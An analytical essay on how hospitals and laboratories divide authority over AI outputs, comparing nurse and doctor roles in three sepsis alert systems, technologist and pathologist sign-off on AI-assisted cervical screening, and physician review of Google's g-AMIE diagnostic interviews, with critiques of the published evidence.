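When an attending agreed to treat, the nurse wrote a "significant event note" in the patient's record so that the admitting doctor could finish the bundle. Sendak and colleagues mention no such note for a patient whom the attending thought was not septic. The nurse moved that patient's card to another list, perhaps with a short comment. The weekly reports to Duke's oversight committee covered the number of new patients, how long each card waited before the nurse moved it, how many patients went on the treatment list and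 how many got their bundle on time. They did not include how often attendings rejected the alert, which the hospital would need to know to check whether those rejections were right.

### Johns Hopkins: everyone sees the alert, but those who order treatment judge it

TREWS has a page in the electronic record with sections for the nurse's assessment, evaluating the alert and managing treatment. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues explain in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) that all users can see all three sections, but their scope of practice determines what they can do there. The software prompts "providers" to evaluate each alert. American hospitals use this word for doctors and usually for others who may write orders, such as nurse practitioners. A provider can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Only providers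 can place orders through the page.

A bedside nurse can therefore see the alert and record an assessment, but the published description includes no way for her to confirm or dismiss the alert. She can still act on it. An emergency nurse told the researchers that staff tried to get flagged patients seen by a provider sooner, or started some of the work at triage. Her access is close to the view-only access that some hospitals give nurses, except that she can also record her own findings.

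Providers also asked for the alert to wait until there was a sign that an organ was failing, and this hospital's version did so. The delay shortened the warning time, but it meant that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to check. At Duke, by contrast, doctors complained that some patients with red cards looked perfectly well.

Johns Hopkins could count how many alerts were evaluated because staff enter their verdicts on the page. A companion study, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), covered two years at five hospitals. Henry and colleagues report that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts in that study, and that staff evaluated 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall. Most alert systems either get a response to between 6% and 45% of their alerts or need dedicated staff, as Duke's did.

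Providers confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or roughly 10,700. Smith's article for the American Medical Association, *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, reports that researchers later identified 9,805 sepsis cases from the records, of which TREWS had caught 82%, or about 8,000. Providers therefore confirmed about 2,700 more alerts than the number of sepsis cases, by the researchers' definition, that TREWS caught. Some patients may have had more than one alert, and doctors may treat suspected sepsis that later turns out to be something else. A confirmation in the log records a clinician's judgement at the time, and an auditor should not use it as proof that the alert was right.

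### UC San Diego: the emergency nurse decides whether to call

COMPOSER calculates a patient's sepsis risk every hour, and if the risk is high enough, an alert appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) lists the nurse's three choices: "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" and "will notify MD immediately". The last lets the nurse open a secure chat with the doctor from inside the alert. If the nurse closes the chart without choosing, the system records the alert as unacknowledged.

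The first button is an override, which the nurse can use without a countersignature. It stops the alert from reappearing for eight hours, and the other two stop it for twelve. Beebe, who worked at another University of California hospital, believed that she needed a doctor's approval to do much the same thing. The nurse at UC San Diego can't order antibiotics or rule out sepsis on the doctor's behalf, but her choice determines whether the doctor gets a message now or has to notice the problem some other way.

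The doctor's one other clue is a small blue cross that appears in their view of the record when a patient's risk crosses the threshold, according to Brooks (2024), in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*. The cross is deliberately easy to miss because doctors already get so many pop-ups. Gabriel Wardi, an emergency doctor who helped to evaluate COMPOSER, told Brooks that the hospital chose nurses because they have the most contact with patients. Its emergency nurses look after at most four patients each, while a doctor may have more than a dozen.

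The alerts were infrequent enough for this to work, at about 235 a month across two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% unacknowledged and answered about 55% by saying that they would notify the doctor, almost exactly the share that nurses passed on in the invented 1,000-patient example. Unlike the example, this study does not report how many of the patients whose alerts nurses held back had sepsis. Some did, because Boussina and colleagues analysed how quickly septic patients received antibiotics after a nurse had chosen "no infection suspected".

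The log also has a gap around the doctor's decision. "Will notify MD immediately" records only what the nurse intends to do, and the alert then goes quiet for twelve hours, whether or not the doctor has read the message. Boussina and colleagues describe no matching button for the doctor, so an auditor would have to look through the chat and the orders to find out what the doctor decided. If a patient died of sepsis after an alert, an inquiry at UC San Diego would start with the nurse's response, whereas one at Johns Hopkins would start with the provider's, because those are the easiest to find.

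### Persuading a doctor of higher rank

In the Duke workflow, most of the nurse's difficulties came when she phoned the doctor. She was calling a senior doctor she often did not know, about a patient she had never seen, because of a score she could not explain. Rapid response nurses and emergency doctors had little contact with each other before Sepsis Watch.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, began studying the project while Duke was still building it. Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit. After two years of research, she and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published a longer account, *Repairing Innovation*. They argue that a new tool breaks existing social arrangements, and that somebody has to repair them before the tool can work. At Duke, nurses did most of this repair. They had to work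 around the professional hierarchy and put emotional effort into telling doctors about risk scores in a way that doctors would accept.

Nurses told Sandhu that they grouped several patients from one area into a single call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some opened by asking whether it was a good time. Others mentioned a detail from the chart early on to show that they had read it and were not just reading out a score. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, which introduces a discussion with Duke staff, adds that nurses asked doctors how they were in order to judge their mood.

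Doctors sometimes asked why the software had flagged a patient as at risk. Dina Sarro, a nurse who helped develop Sepsis Watch, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm. Duke's clinical leaders had knowingly accepted a model that was harder to interpret in return for more accurate alerts, and in practice this meant that nurses had to face the doctors' questions.

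The doctors had their own reasons to be short with the callers. A call could interrupt a resuscitation. One attending reported getting a Sepsis Watch call about an hour after every blood culture order. The model's developers had deliberately included tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, because these inputs made the model more accurate. As a result, doctors were sometimes called about patients they already suspected had sepsis. Several doctors still preferred calls to pop-ups, which they were more likely to ignore.

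According to one nurse, some doctors at first asked whether the calls had to do with a lawsuit, and worried that they could be liable for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. If a doctor misses sepsis in a crowded department, the mistake is much easier to prove when a named nurse has phoned about that patient. Sandhu found that relations between nurses and doctors improved as they got used to the calls, but does not say that anyone settled the legal question.

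The nurses were just as careful about their own position. One said that she did not argue when a doctor was not worried about sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and she was "looking at a computer screen". Hart, by contrast, was at the bedside in Henderson and could point to the catheter. Another nurse thought that telling an emergency doctor to start antibiotics would be poorly received. Neither Sandhu nor Sendak and colleagues describe a second doctor whom a nurse could call if she thought the first was wrong.

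Hardly any of this effort left a record. A nurse told Sandhu that she might wait an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency. The weekly report would show that a card had stayed on the first list for two hours, and a manager could easily conclude that she was slow. The report would not show whether she had spent the time trying to reach the doctor, waiting for a blood result or attending to a patient on another floor, since she did Sepsis Watch on top of her other duties.

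This also makes it harder to know what the software contributed. Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation* reports that hospital managers believed Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls themselves had improved care by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. One attending described imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses looking down from upstairs and waiting for the phone to ring. A hospital that bought the model but sent its alerts to a screen would not get that effect.

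### What happened to patients

The published evaluations differ so much in design that nobody can rank the three arrangements by their results.

| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after launch (planned) | Septic patients with an alert confirmed within three hours, against those without | All septic patients before launch, against all after it |
| Septic patients | 1,377 before launch | 6,877 | 5,065 before, 1,152 after |
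| Response to alerts | No rate in the 2020 study | 89% evaluated | 94% acknowledged; about 55% "will notify" |
| Deaths in hospital | 8.9% before launch; no later figure in the 2020 study | 3.3 percentage points lower with quick confirmation | 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast |

Duke's 2020 study describes how the hospital introduced Sepsis Watch but reports no patient outcomes. The planned trial would compare bundle completion before and after the launch, with deaths as a secondary outcome. Four years later, Boussina and colleagues wrote that Duke had still not reported such outcomes. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, states that Sepsis Watch improved bundle completion, but the figures it cites, such as 62.16% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are Duke's from before the launch.

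Several attendings told Sandhu that emergency doctors at a large teaching hospital were already good at spotting sepsis, and that the tool would be more useful to residents or small hospitals. Yet before the launch, only 51% of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis had received antibiotics, a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues) and blood cultures within three hours. The doctors may have recognised sepsis but not completed every step, and a nurse with a checklist can help with that even if she never spots a case before they do.

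Boussina and colleagues compared 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 145 days after it. Deaths among septic patients fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The headline reduction is larger, at 1.9 points (interval 0.3 to 3.5), because it compares the 9.5% with a statistical forecast of the death rate without COMPOSER. That forecast was 11.4%, after adjusting for the season, how busy the departments were, patients' other illnesses and similar factors. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a forecast rise in deaths that did not occur, so the result depends on how accurate the forecast was.

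The reduction amounts to 22 lives over the five months. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that Andre Holder, a doctor who researches prediction models and was not involved in the study, had no major concerns about its method. I am less comfortable with the size of the effect. There were about 1,120 alerts in the period, at 235 a month. In earlier testing, only 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct at the chosen sensitivity. If that held in live use, about 225 septic patients had a correct alert, and at the forecast death rate about 26 of them would have died. Saving 22 of those 26 is hard to believe. The live alerts may have been more accurate than in testing, or the patients they flagged may have been much sicker than average. Much of the improvement may also have come from staff thinking more about sepsis in general, a possibility Boussina and colleagues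 raise.

Deaths fell significantly in the department at the "safety net" hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance, but not in the one at the specialist referral hospital. Nurses at both used the same alert with the same buttons, so the difference in deaths is not explained by who had authority over the alert. Bundle completion rose at both. The study did not look at patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it cannot show how many of them got unnecessary antibiotics.

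### Why quick confirmation proves little about roles

The TREWS result comes from *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, which Adams and colleagues published in 2022. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that summarises the study, gives the reduction in deaths as 3.3 percentage points (interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms. This does not prove that having providers confirm alerts saves lives, because nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response. Providers decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and their reasons may also have affected who survived.

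Suppose, with invented numbers, that TREWS flags 600 septic patients and that the speed of the response makes no difference to any of them. Half have textbook signs, and 10% of these die. The other half have a confusing illness, and 20% of these die. Providers find the textbook cases easier, and confirm 80% of them within three hours but 40% of the confusing ones.

The quick group then contains 240 textbook patients and 120 confusing ones. Twenty-four of each die, so the death rate is 48 in 360, or 13.3%. The slow group contains 60 textbook patients, of whom 6 die, and 180 confusing ones, of whom 36 die, so its death rate is 42 in 240, or 17.5%. Although the confirmation had no effect, the death rate is 4.2 percentage points lower in the quick group, a larger difference than TREWS's reported benefit.

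Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but this corrects only for what the hospital's data capture, including whatever made a case confusing if it was recorded. It cannot correct for a patient who looked well to the doctor at the bedside, or for a night when the department was so overwhelmed that doctors were late with alerts and everything else. The bias could also run the other way. If doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, a real benefit would appear smaller than it is.

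The make-up of the slow group in the comparison of antibiotic timing adds to the difficulty. Smith describes it as patients whose alert a clinician dismissed, confirmed after more than three hours, or never addressed. All the patients had sepsis, so the dismissals were mistakes, at least in hindsight. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they have just confirmed sepsis and usually don't when they have just decided against it. It is therefore unsurprising that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly received antibiotics nearly two hours sooner.

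UC San Diego's antibiotic figures have the same weakness. After adjustment, septic patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse chose "will notify MD immediately" than when the nurse left the alert unanswered. But they also received them about 19 hours sooner when the nurse chose "treatment/workup in progress" to report that somebody had already started. The choice of button partly reflects how obvious the sepsis was. The before-and-after comparison of deaths doesn't have this problem, because it counts every septic patient whatever the nurse did, but other changes over the same period could have affected the result.

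Even a perfect study of quick confirmation would not show who should confirm the alerts. All five Johns Hopkins hospitals used TREWS, and the published study compared fast and slow responses to it. No group allowed bedside nurses to dismiss alerts themselves. A fair test would use one model with one threshold and randomly assign emergency departments to send alerts first to nurses or first to doctors. It would then compare deaths, missed cases, unnecessary antibiotics and interruptions between the two groups.

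Duke's team considered several ways to randomise Sepsis Watch against ordinary care and rejected them all. The small group of intensively trained nurses could not easily set aside their training when dealing with comparison patients. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this problem, and Sendak and colleagues proposed it for later. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomised clusters of patients at one centre. About 68% of septic patients in the group with machine-learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the group without. This is better evidence than any of the American studies provide that an alert can speed up treatment, but the trial did not test who should receive the alert.

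Developers took part in all of these American evaluations. UC San Diego researchers built and tested COMPOSER. Johns Hopkins developed TREWS with the company Bayesian Health, which is listed among the affiliations of Henry and colleagues. Several researchers on the Duke studies are named inventors of Duke's model, which Duke licensed to a company in which they hold no equity.

### The three systems since their launch

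Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019. Researchers have since tested the model on 205,005 patient visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a separate community health system. They tested the model's predictions, and a hospital that adopted the model would still need its own nurses to make the calls. Duke staff had put about 8,000 hours into the project, excluding time from students and trainees, and spent much of the last month before launch building relations between nurses and doctors. It is unclear whether a rapid response nurse still phones the attending physician at Duke in 2026.

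*The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* describes TREWS as widely implemented in the Johns Hopkins network. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study of its effect on deaths a trial, which may wrongly suggest to readers that patients were randomised. The commentary credits the system's success largely to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design it. Their involvement may well have helped, but the commentary also acknowledges that TREWS differs from less successful tools in its training data, its definition of sepsis and the support it got from hospitals.

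By April 2024 UC San Diego was using COMPOSER in all its emergency departments and planned to extend it to the inpatient wards, where patients who develop sepsis tend to do worse. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* also used COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into "probable" and "possible" sepsis. If the nurse-first alert moved to the wards, the hospital would have to reconsider the reasons for choosing nurses, because a ward nurse may have more than four patients and the doctor she notifies at night may never have met the patient.

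## Cervical screening: technologists report normal slides, pathologists report abnormal ones

At UC San Diego, an emergency nurse can dismiss a sepsis alert on her own, but she needs a doctor if the patient is to be treated. American laboratories have divided authority over cervical smears in a similar way since the 1990s. In these smears, also called Pap tests, staff look for abnormal cells that could become cancer. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, reads each slide first. She can report a slide as negative if she thinks it is normal, but a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue) has to confirm any finding she thinks is abnormal.

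### The federal rule

The current eCFR text of 42 CFR 493.1274 requires a "technical supervisor", in practice a pathologist, to confirm and sign certain findings on gynaecological slides. These range from atypical cells of uncertain significance to cancer, and include reactive and reparative changes, which are usually harmless. The rule doesn't require this signature on a negative smear. A technical supervisor must review every non-gynaecological cell sample, even if it looks normal.

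A second person must recheck slides from "at least 10 percent of the gynecologic cases" that technologists call negative. This can be a technical supervisor, a general supervisor or another technologist with enough experience, so a pathologist does not have to see the slide. The laboratory must choose cases at random from its whole caseload and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The recheck "must be completed before reporting patient results", so the laboratory can still correct any miss it finds for that patient.

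The rule also limits how fast technologists work. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of just under five minutes per slide at the fastest permitted pace. Laboratories may not use this maximum as a performance target. The technical supervisor sets a personal limit for each technologist and reassesses it at least every six months, using the rechecks and the pathologist's verdicts on the slides the technologist flagged.

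When a patient has high-grade precancer or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative smears it still holds from the previous five years. If it finds a significant mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue an amended report.

### What Genius shows the technologist

Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System scans the slide and uses AI to choose which cells the technologist sees first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 31 January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*.

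A slide may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a gallery of five rows with six images each, shown beside an image of the whole slide. The technologist can open six more images per row. The AI groups the images by type of finding, prioritising abnormal cells in the first four rows and showing any infectious organisms in the last. It also counts the cells, which helps the technologist judge whether the sample is adequate. She must look through the entire gallery and can zoom in anywhere on the slide. If she is still unsure, she examines the glass slide under a microscope.

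The AI selects cells, although the row where an image appears hints at a diagnosis. The technologist and pathologist make the diagnosis and are responsible for it. The federal rule requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated devices but does not change who signs. If the technologist decides that the cells in a suspicious row are normal, she can report a negative result without asking anyone. If she agrees that they are suspicious, the slide goes to a pathologist.

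Each Genius review counts as half a slide towards the daily limit of 100, so a technologist may review up to 200 cases a day using Genius alone. A full microscope reading counts as one slide, and a case read both ways counts as one and a half. In one of FDA's examples, 180 digital reviews and six cases read both ways count as 99 slides.

A technologist who reads 200 cases in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each. To support the half-slide count, Hologic timed 12 technologists, whose median times ranged from under a minute to about two and a half minutes. Speed and accuracy were barely related. But comparing 12 people cannot show what happens when one of them speeds up. The participants were also not working on the study full time, so the results don't show how well a technologist reads her 190th case of the day.

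### The study behind the authorisation

The accuracy study used 1,994 slides from four American laboratories. At each laboratory, three pairs of one technologist and one pathologist each read all of that laboratory's slides. They used a microscope first, then Hologic's older ThinPrep Imaging System, then Genius, with at least two weeks between readings. A separate panel of experts examined the slides to decide the correct answers, so the study measured agreement with experts and did not check the results against biopsies.

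| | Microscope | Genius |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade precancer or cancer recognised as such | 74.0% | 81.5% |
| Other slides correctly kept below that grade | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Normal slides correctly called normal | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| All abnormal slides wrongly called negative | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| High-grade precancer wrongly called negative | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Cancer wrongly called negative | 1 of 96 readings | 4 of 96 readings |

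The last three rows matter more for the division of authority than the headline gain of 7.5 percentage points in the first row. If a technologist flags a high-grade slide as low-grade, a pathologist still sees it and can correct the grade, but a pathologist may never see a slide she calls negative. Genius reduced this mistake for milder abnormalities but not for high-grade precancer, which the pairs called negative in 23 of 762 readings with each method. The cancer figures are too small to show a difference.

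The first-row gain also came almost entirely from one laboratory, where recognition of high-grade disease rose from 54.4% with the microscope to 83.8% with Genius. The other three laboratories together scored 80.1% with the microscope and 80.7% with Genius, and at one of them recognition fell from 87.4% to 77.5%. The fixed order may also have helped Genius, because the readers had already seen every slide twice.

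### Results from 2025 and 2026

A laboratory in Dallas has since produced two studies, both with co-authors from Hologic. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, tested 1,500 consecutive cases in a simulation. The average review time per case fell from 138 seconds with the older imaging system to 70 with Genius, but the share of cases called abnormal rose from 6.3% to 10.0%, and agreement with the original diagnosis on negative slides fell from 96.1% to 92.0%. Murphy and colleagues had no biopsies to show whether each extra abnormal result was a false alarm or an abnormality that the original readers had missed.

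Cases sent to a pathologist rose from 153 to 247. Pathologists read faster with Genius, so their total time hardly changed, at roughly two and a half hours. Technologists accounted for nearly all the time saved.

Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, followed the same laboratory into routine use, with 512,177 cases from before and after it introduced Genius in August 2024. The average number of cases per technologist per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7. One newer technologist went from 61 a day to 122, which would exceed the federal limit of 100 if every Genius case counted as a whole slide. Some of that increase may have come from experience. The share of negative results fell from 93.8% to 91.8%, and pathologists' reviews rose from 106 a day to 145.

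Weatherhead and colleagues interpret the extra abnormal results as better detection, but they did not check them against biopsies either. They acknowledge that staff may still have been learning the system. They cite Doxtader and Booth's 2025 study of 596 tests, *Papanicolaou test interpretation utilizing the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, as evidence from biopsy-confirmed cases that Genius finds more severe disease than a microscope does.

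### What a 10% recheck finds

In an invented batch of 1,000 slides, 75 are abnormal. The technologist flags 70 of these and misses 5. To keep the sums simple, suppose she raises no false alarms. She then calls 930 slides negative, 925 of them correctly.

A random 10% recheck covers 93 of the 930 slides. On average it includes 0.5 of the 5 misses, and there is a 59% chance that it includes none. Even if the second reader never makes a mistake, the laboratory catches only about one missed slide for every 2,000 slides.

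The recheck works better for estimating the technologist's error rate over time. After 20 such batches, the laboratory will have rechecked 1,860 negatives and can expect to have found 10 misses, or 0.54%, which matches the true rate of 5 in 930. But those batches contain 20,000 slides, which is 200 days' work at the full manual limit, and chance could easily make the count 7 or 13.

Real second readers do much worse than this. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite earlier research in which rechecks caught only 30% of missed abnormalities and none of the more serious ones. At 30%, the expected number of rescues in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The laboratory would also believe that its technologist catches about 98% of abnormal slides, when the true figure is 93%. Renshaw and colleagues report a similar gap in practice,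 with most laboratories that use rechecks claiming to catch well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%.

Rechecking slides from high-risk patients is more likely to help somebody. Suppose that 93 of the 930 negatives come from high-risk women, and that these include 2 of the 5 misses. If the laboratory rechecks 46 of them and 47 of the other 837, it can expect to include about 1.2 misses, compared with 0.5 if it chose 93 slides at random. It must then calculate each group's error rate separately and weight it by the group's size. Pooling the results would put the technologist's error rate at more than twice its true value. If the laboratory rechecked only the 93 high-risk slides, it would include both of their misses but learn nothing about the other three.

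The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* caps high-risk slides at half of the 10%. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2015), explained that each laboratory must set its own policy for choosing cases, and that the patient information it uses should include any earlier results. This depends on the laboratory having that information, so a woman whose doctor leaves an abnormal smear off the request form may look low-risk.

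### Whether the pathologist is checking the right error

A false abnormal result usually comes to light because the patient has more tests, typically a close examination of the cervix and a biopsy. These can be uncomfortable and turn out to be unnecessary, which is a good reason for a pathologist to confirm the result first. A false normal result leads to no further tests, so it may go unnoticed until the patient's next smear or until she has symptoms.

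This can take years. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit, carried out between 2018 and 2021, of about three million smears from 2010 to 2013. The audit identified 613 potential false negatives among women who later had invasive cancer, or 2.1 for every 10,000 negative results. Laboratories refused or were unable to hand over some of the slides. The American five-year look-back also starts only after a later test has found serious disease, and it depends on the laboratory still having the old slide.

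The rule therefore has pathologists, the more senior role, check for false positives, which later tests would probably expose anyway. It lets technologists finalise normal results, which nobody has a reason to question. By contrast, where only a clinician may deny insurance cover, the senior person makes the decision that would leave the patient without care.

Volume is the main argument for the rule. More than nine in ten smears at the Dallas laboratory are negative. If pathologists had to confirm those too, they would have roughly five times as many reviews and might well sign most of them after little more than a glance. Technologists are also trained specifically for this work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* for their qualifications requires a state licence where the state issues one, and normally either graduation from an accredited school or certification. Finding a few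 abnormal cells among thousands is a different skill from interpreting them, and a medical degree does not necessarily make someone better at finding them. Precancer also usually develops slowly, so if one smear misses it, the next may detect it.

However, training does not make technologists equally accurate. When Renshaw and colleagues studied 51,792 smears at a Montreal hospital, individual technologists caught between 64% and 100% of abnormal slides. Some had read only a few hundred slides, so chance may explain part of that range. In Dallas, 72.7% of cases had only one reviewer. A 10% sample gives little protection to a patient whose only reviewer is at the lower end of the range.

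AI could weaken the recheck further if the second reader looks at the same gallery, because any abnormal cell the software left out would be missing both times. The Dallas laboratory avoids this by rechecking the full glass slides under a microscope, but the federal rule does not specify a method. Omissions appear uncommon. In a separate test of 30 abnormal slides, technologists found at least one abnormal image in the gallery in all 810 readings, but 30 slides are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as one slide in ten.

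Other countries have given every negative slide a quick check instead of thoroughly rechecking a few. *Technological advances*, a review of screening in Wales, describes a 60-second recheck of every slide that the first reader called negative or inadequate. In Montreal, a technologist prescreened every routine slide with a quick look before a colleague read it in full. The laboratory could then count how many of the confirmed abnormal slides the quick look had caught, and correct its error estimates for those it had missed. *Efficiency of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, a Brazilian thesis (Tavares, 2007), compared the methods. The random 10% review found 7 additional abnormal smears, a review of patients with clinical risk factors found 32, and rapid prescreening found 132.

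In the invented batch, a one-minute look at all 930 negatives would take 15.5 hours, about twice as long as rereading 93 slides at five minutes each. Genius could free up some of that time. The Dallas laboratory used the time it saved to read about the same number of cases with fewer technologists, an average of 8.1 a day instead of 10.4. A laboratory could instead use part of the time saved for a second look at every negative.

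## Google's g-AMIE study: the AI takes the history and a doctor signs

In American cervical screening, a technologist can finalise a normal result without a doctor. Google has tested a stricter rule for software that interviews patients. A doctor must approve every diagnosis and treatment plan before the patient receives it. The software, g-AMIE, is a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that runs on Google's Gemini language models. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because g-AMIE may not give individual medical advice during the interview. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls the arrangement "asynchronous oversight", meaning that the doctor reviews the interview afterwards.

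### From interview to signature

The patient types answers to g-AMIE's questions in a chat window. The software first asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to help tell them apart. It then summarises what the patient has told it, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

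Next, the software writes a note in SOAP format, which is common in medical records. The Subjective part gives the patient's account, and the Objective part gives measurements such as temperature. The Assessment lists the possible diagnoses with reasons, and the Plan sets out tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up. The software also drafts a message to the patient that explains the diagnosis and next steps in plain language.

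A primary care doctor, the overseer, later opens the case in an interface called the clinician cockpit. Google designed it with ten outpatient doctors, who all preferred notes in the SOAP format and wanted the transcript beside the note. The overseer can edit any part of the note and the drafted message. She then either signs the message, which finalises the diagnosis and plan, or asks for a follow-up consultation. She is accountable for the decision even if she leaves the draft unchanged.

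### What counted as individual advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to that patient, such as a medicine, test, referral or lifestyle change. Patients often press for a diagnosis, and a language model tuned to be helpful may give one, so the researchers supplemented the model's instructions with a separate guardrail program. It checks each reply before the patient sees it and, if it detects advice, rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts.

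To build and test this program, the researchers asked three medical students to label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students agreed on 80% of them. The researchers averaged the labels of the two students who agreed with each other most, and the program matched that average about 96% of the time. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how many turns contained advice. If only 4 in 100 did, a program that never flagged a turn would also score 96%.

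In the main experiment, an independent doctor read each finished conversation and judged whether it contained individual advice, which was against the rules. g-AMIE followed this rule in 90.0% of its consultations, and none of the rest was a definite breach. Under the same rule, nurse practitioners and physician assistants complied in 91.7% of cases and primary care doctors in 71.7%. The doctors definitely broke the rule in 15% of their consultations. One said they would order blood work for a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication because it was important to adjust the dose. Doctors ordinarily say such things, and this was a breach only because no overseer had approved it.

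The doubtful cases for g-AMIE were milder, such as telling a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, caution that each conversation had only one rating, although raters in earlier work had often disagreed about what counts as advice.

The restriction can leave a patient waiting for urgent help. One actor played a 47-year-old woman with a probable stomach ulcer, who mentioned near the end that she had vomited something like coffee grounds. This can be a sign of bleeding. The software replied that this could be significant and added it to her information. When she asked whether she might have cancer, the software said that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would email instructions. A doctor on the phone might have sent her to hospital at once. Under delayed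 review, her safety depends on how soon somebody opens the case, and Vedadi and colleagues do not set a time limit.

Other systems involve a clinician during the conversation. At Alan, a telehealth company, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can take over from it. Vedadi and colleagues object that this makes the number of patients depend on how many clinicians are free at that moment. Delayed review lets a doctor review the cases later, although each patient still needs some of her time.

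### Sixty cases, played three times each

The study used the format of an objective structured clinical examination, in which medical students interview actors who play patients. An examination laboratory wrote 60 cases, each with a correct diagnosis, a list of appropriate next steps and ten warning signs ("red flags") to ask about. Half of the conditions were ones that physician assistants are expected to diagnose or manage independently under British guidance. The researchers chose harder conditions on average so that oversight would matter.

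The same actor played each case once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 interviewing doctors were fairly junior, with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The 10 nurse practitioners had a median of 8 years, and the 10 physician assistants had a median of 6. All of them wrote their own SOAP notes and messages after the interview.

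Another 20 primary care doctors acted as overseers. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and all had supervised colleagues before. The researchers did not tell them who had taken each history, and asked them to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Nineteen other primary care doctors then rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

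| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the ban on individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Red flags covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan (automated rating) | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Overseer approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
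| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Record sufficient for the patient's later care | 80.0% | 75.0% | 53.3% |

The actors also preferred g-AMIE, rating it higher for empathy, listening and putting them at ease. A Gemini model produced the two automated ratings and may have favoured g-AMIE, which also runs on Gemini, but the human raters also found g-AMIE's diagnoses more appropriate. g-AMIE's plans, like those of every other group, left out most of the recommended next steps, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better than g-AMIE at recommending suitable follow-up.

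### What the overseers changed

The overseers approved g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. They edited a great deal before approving. Across all three groups, they thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change. They changed the Plan most often, for example by adding a test or moving the patient to more urgent care. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human ones, and the overseers shortened them, often by cutting its reasons for the diagnoses it listed.

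The independent raters did not find that the overseers' edits reliably improved the result. Edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 cases, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43. The same overseers improved the diagnosis in 12 of the primary care doctors' cases and 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up better.

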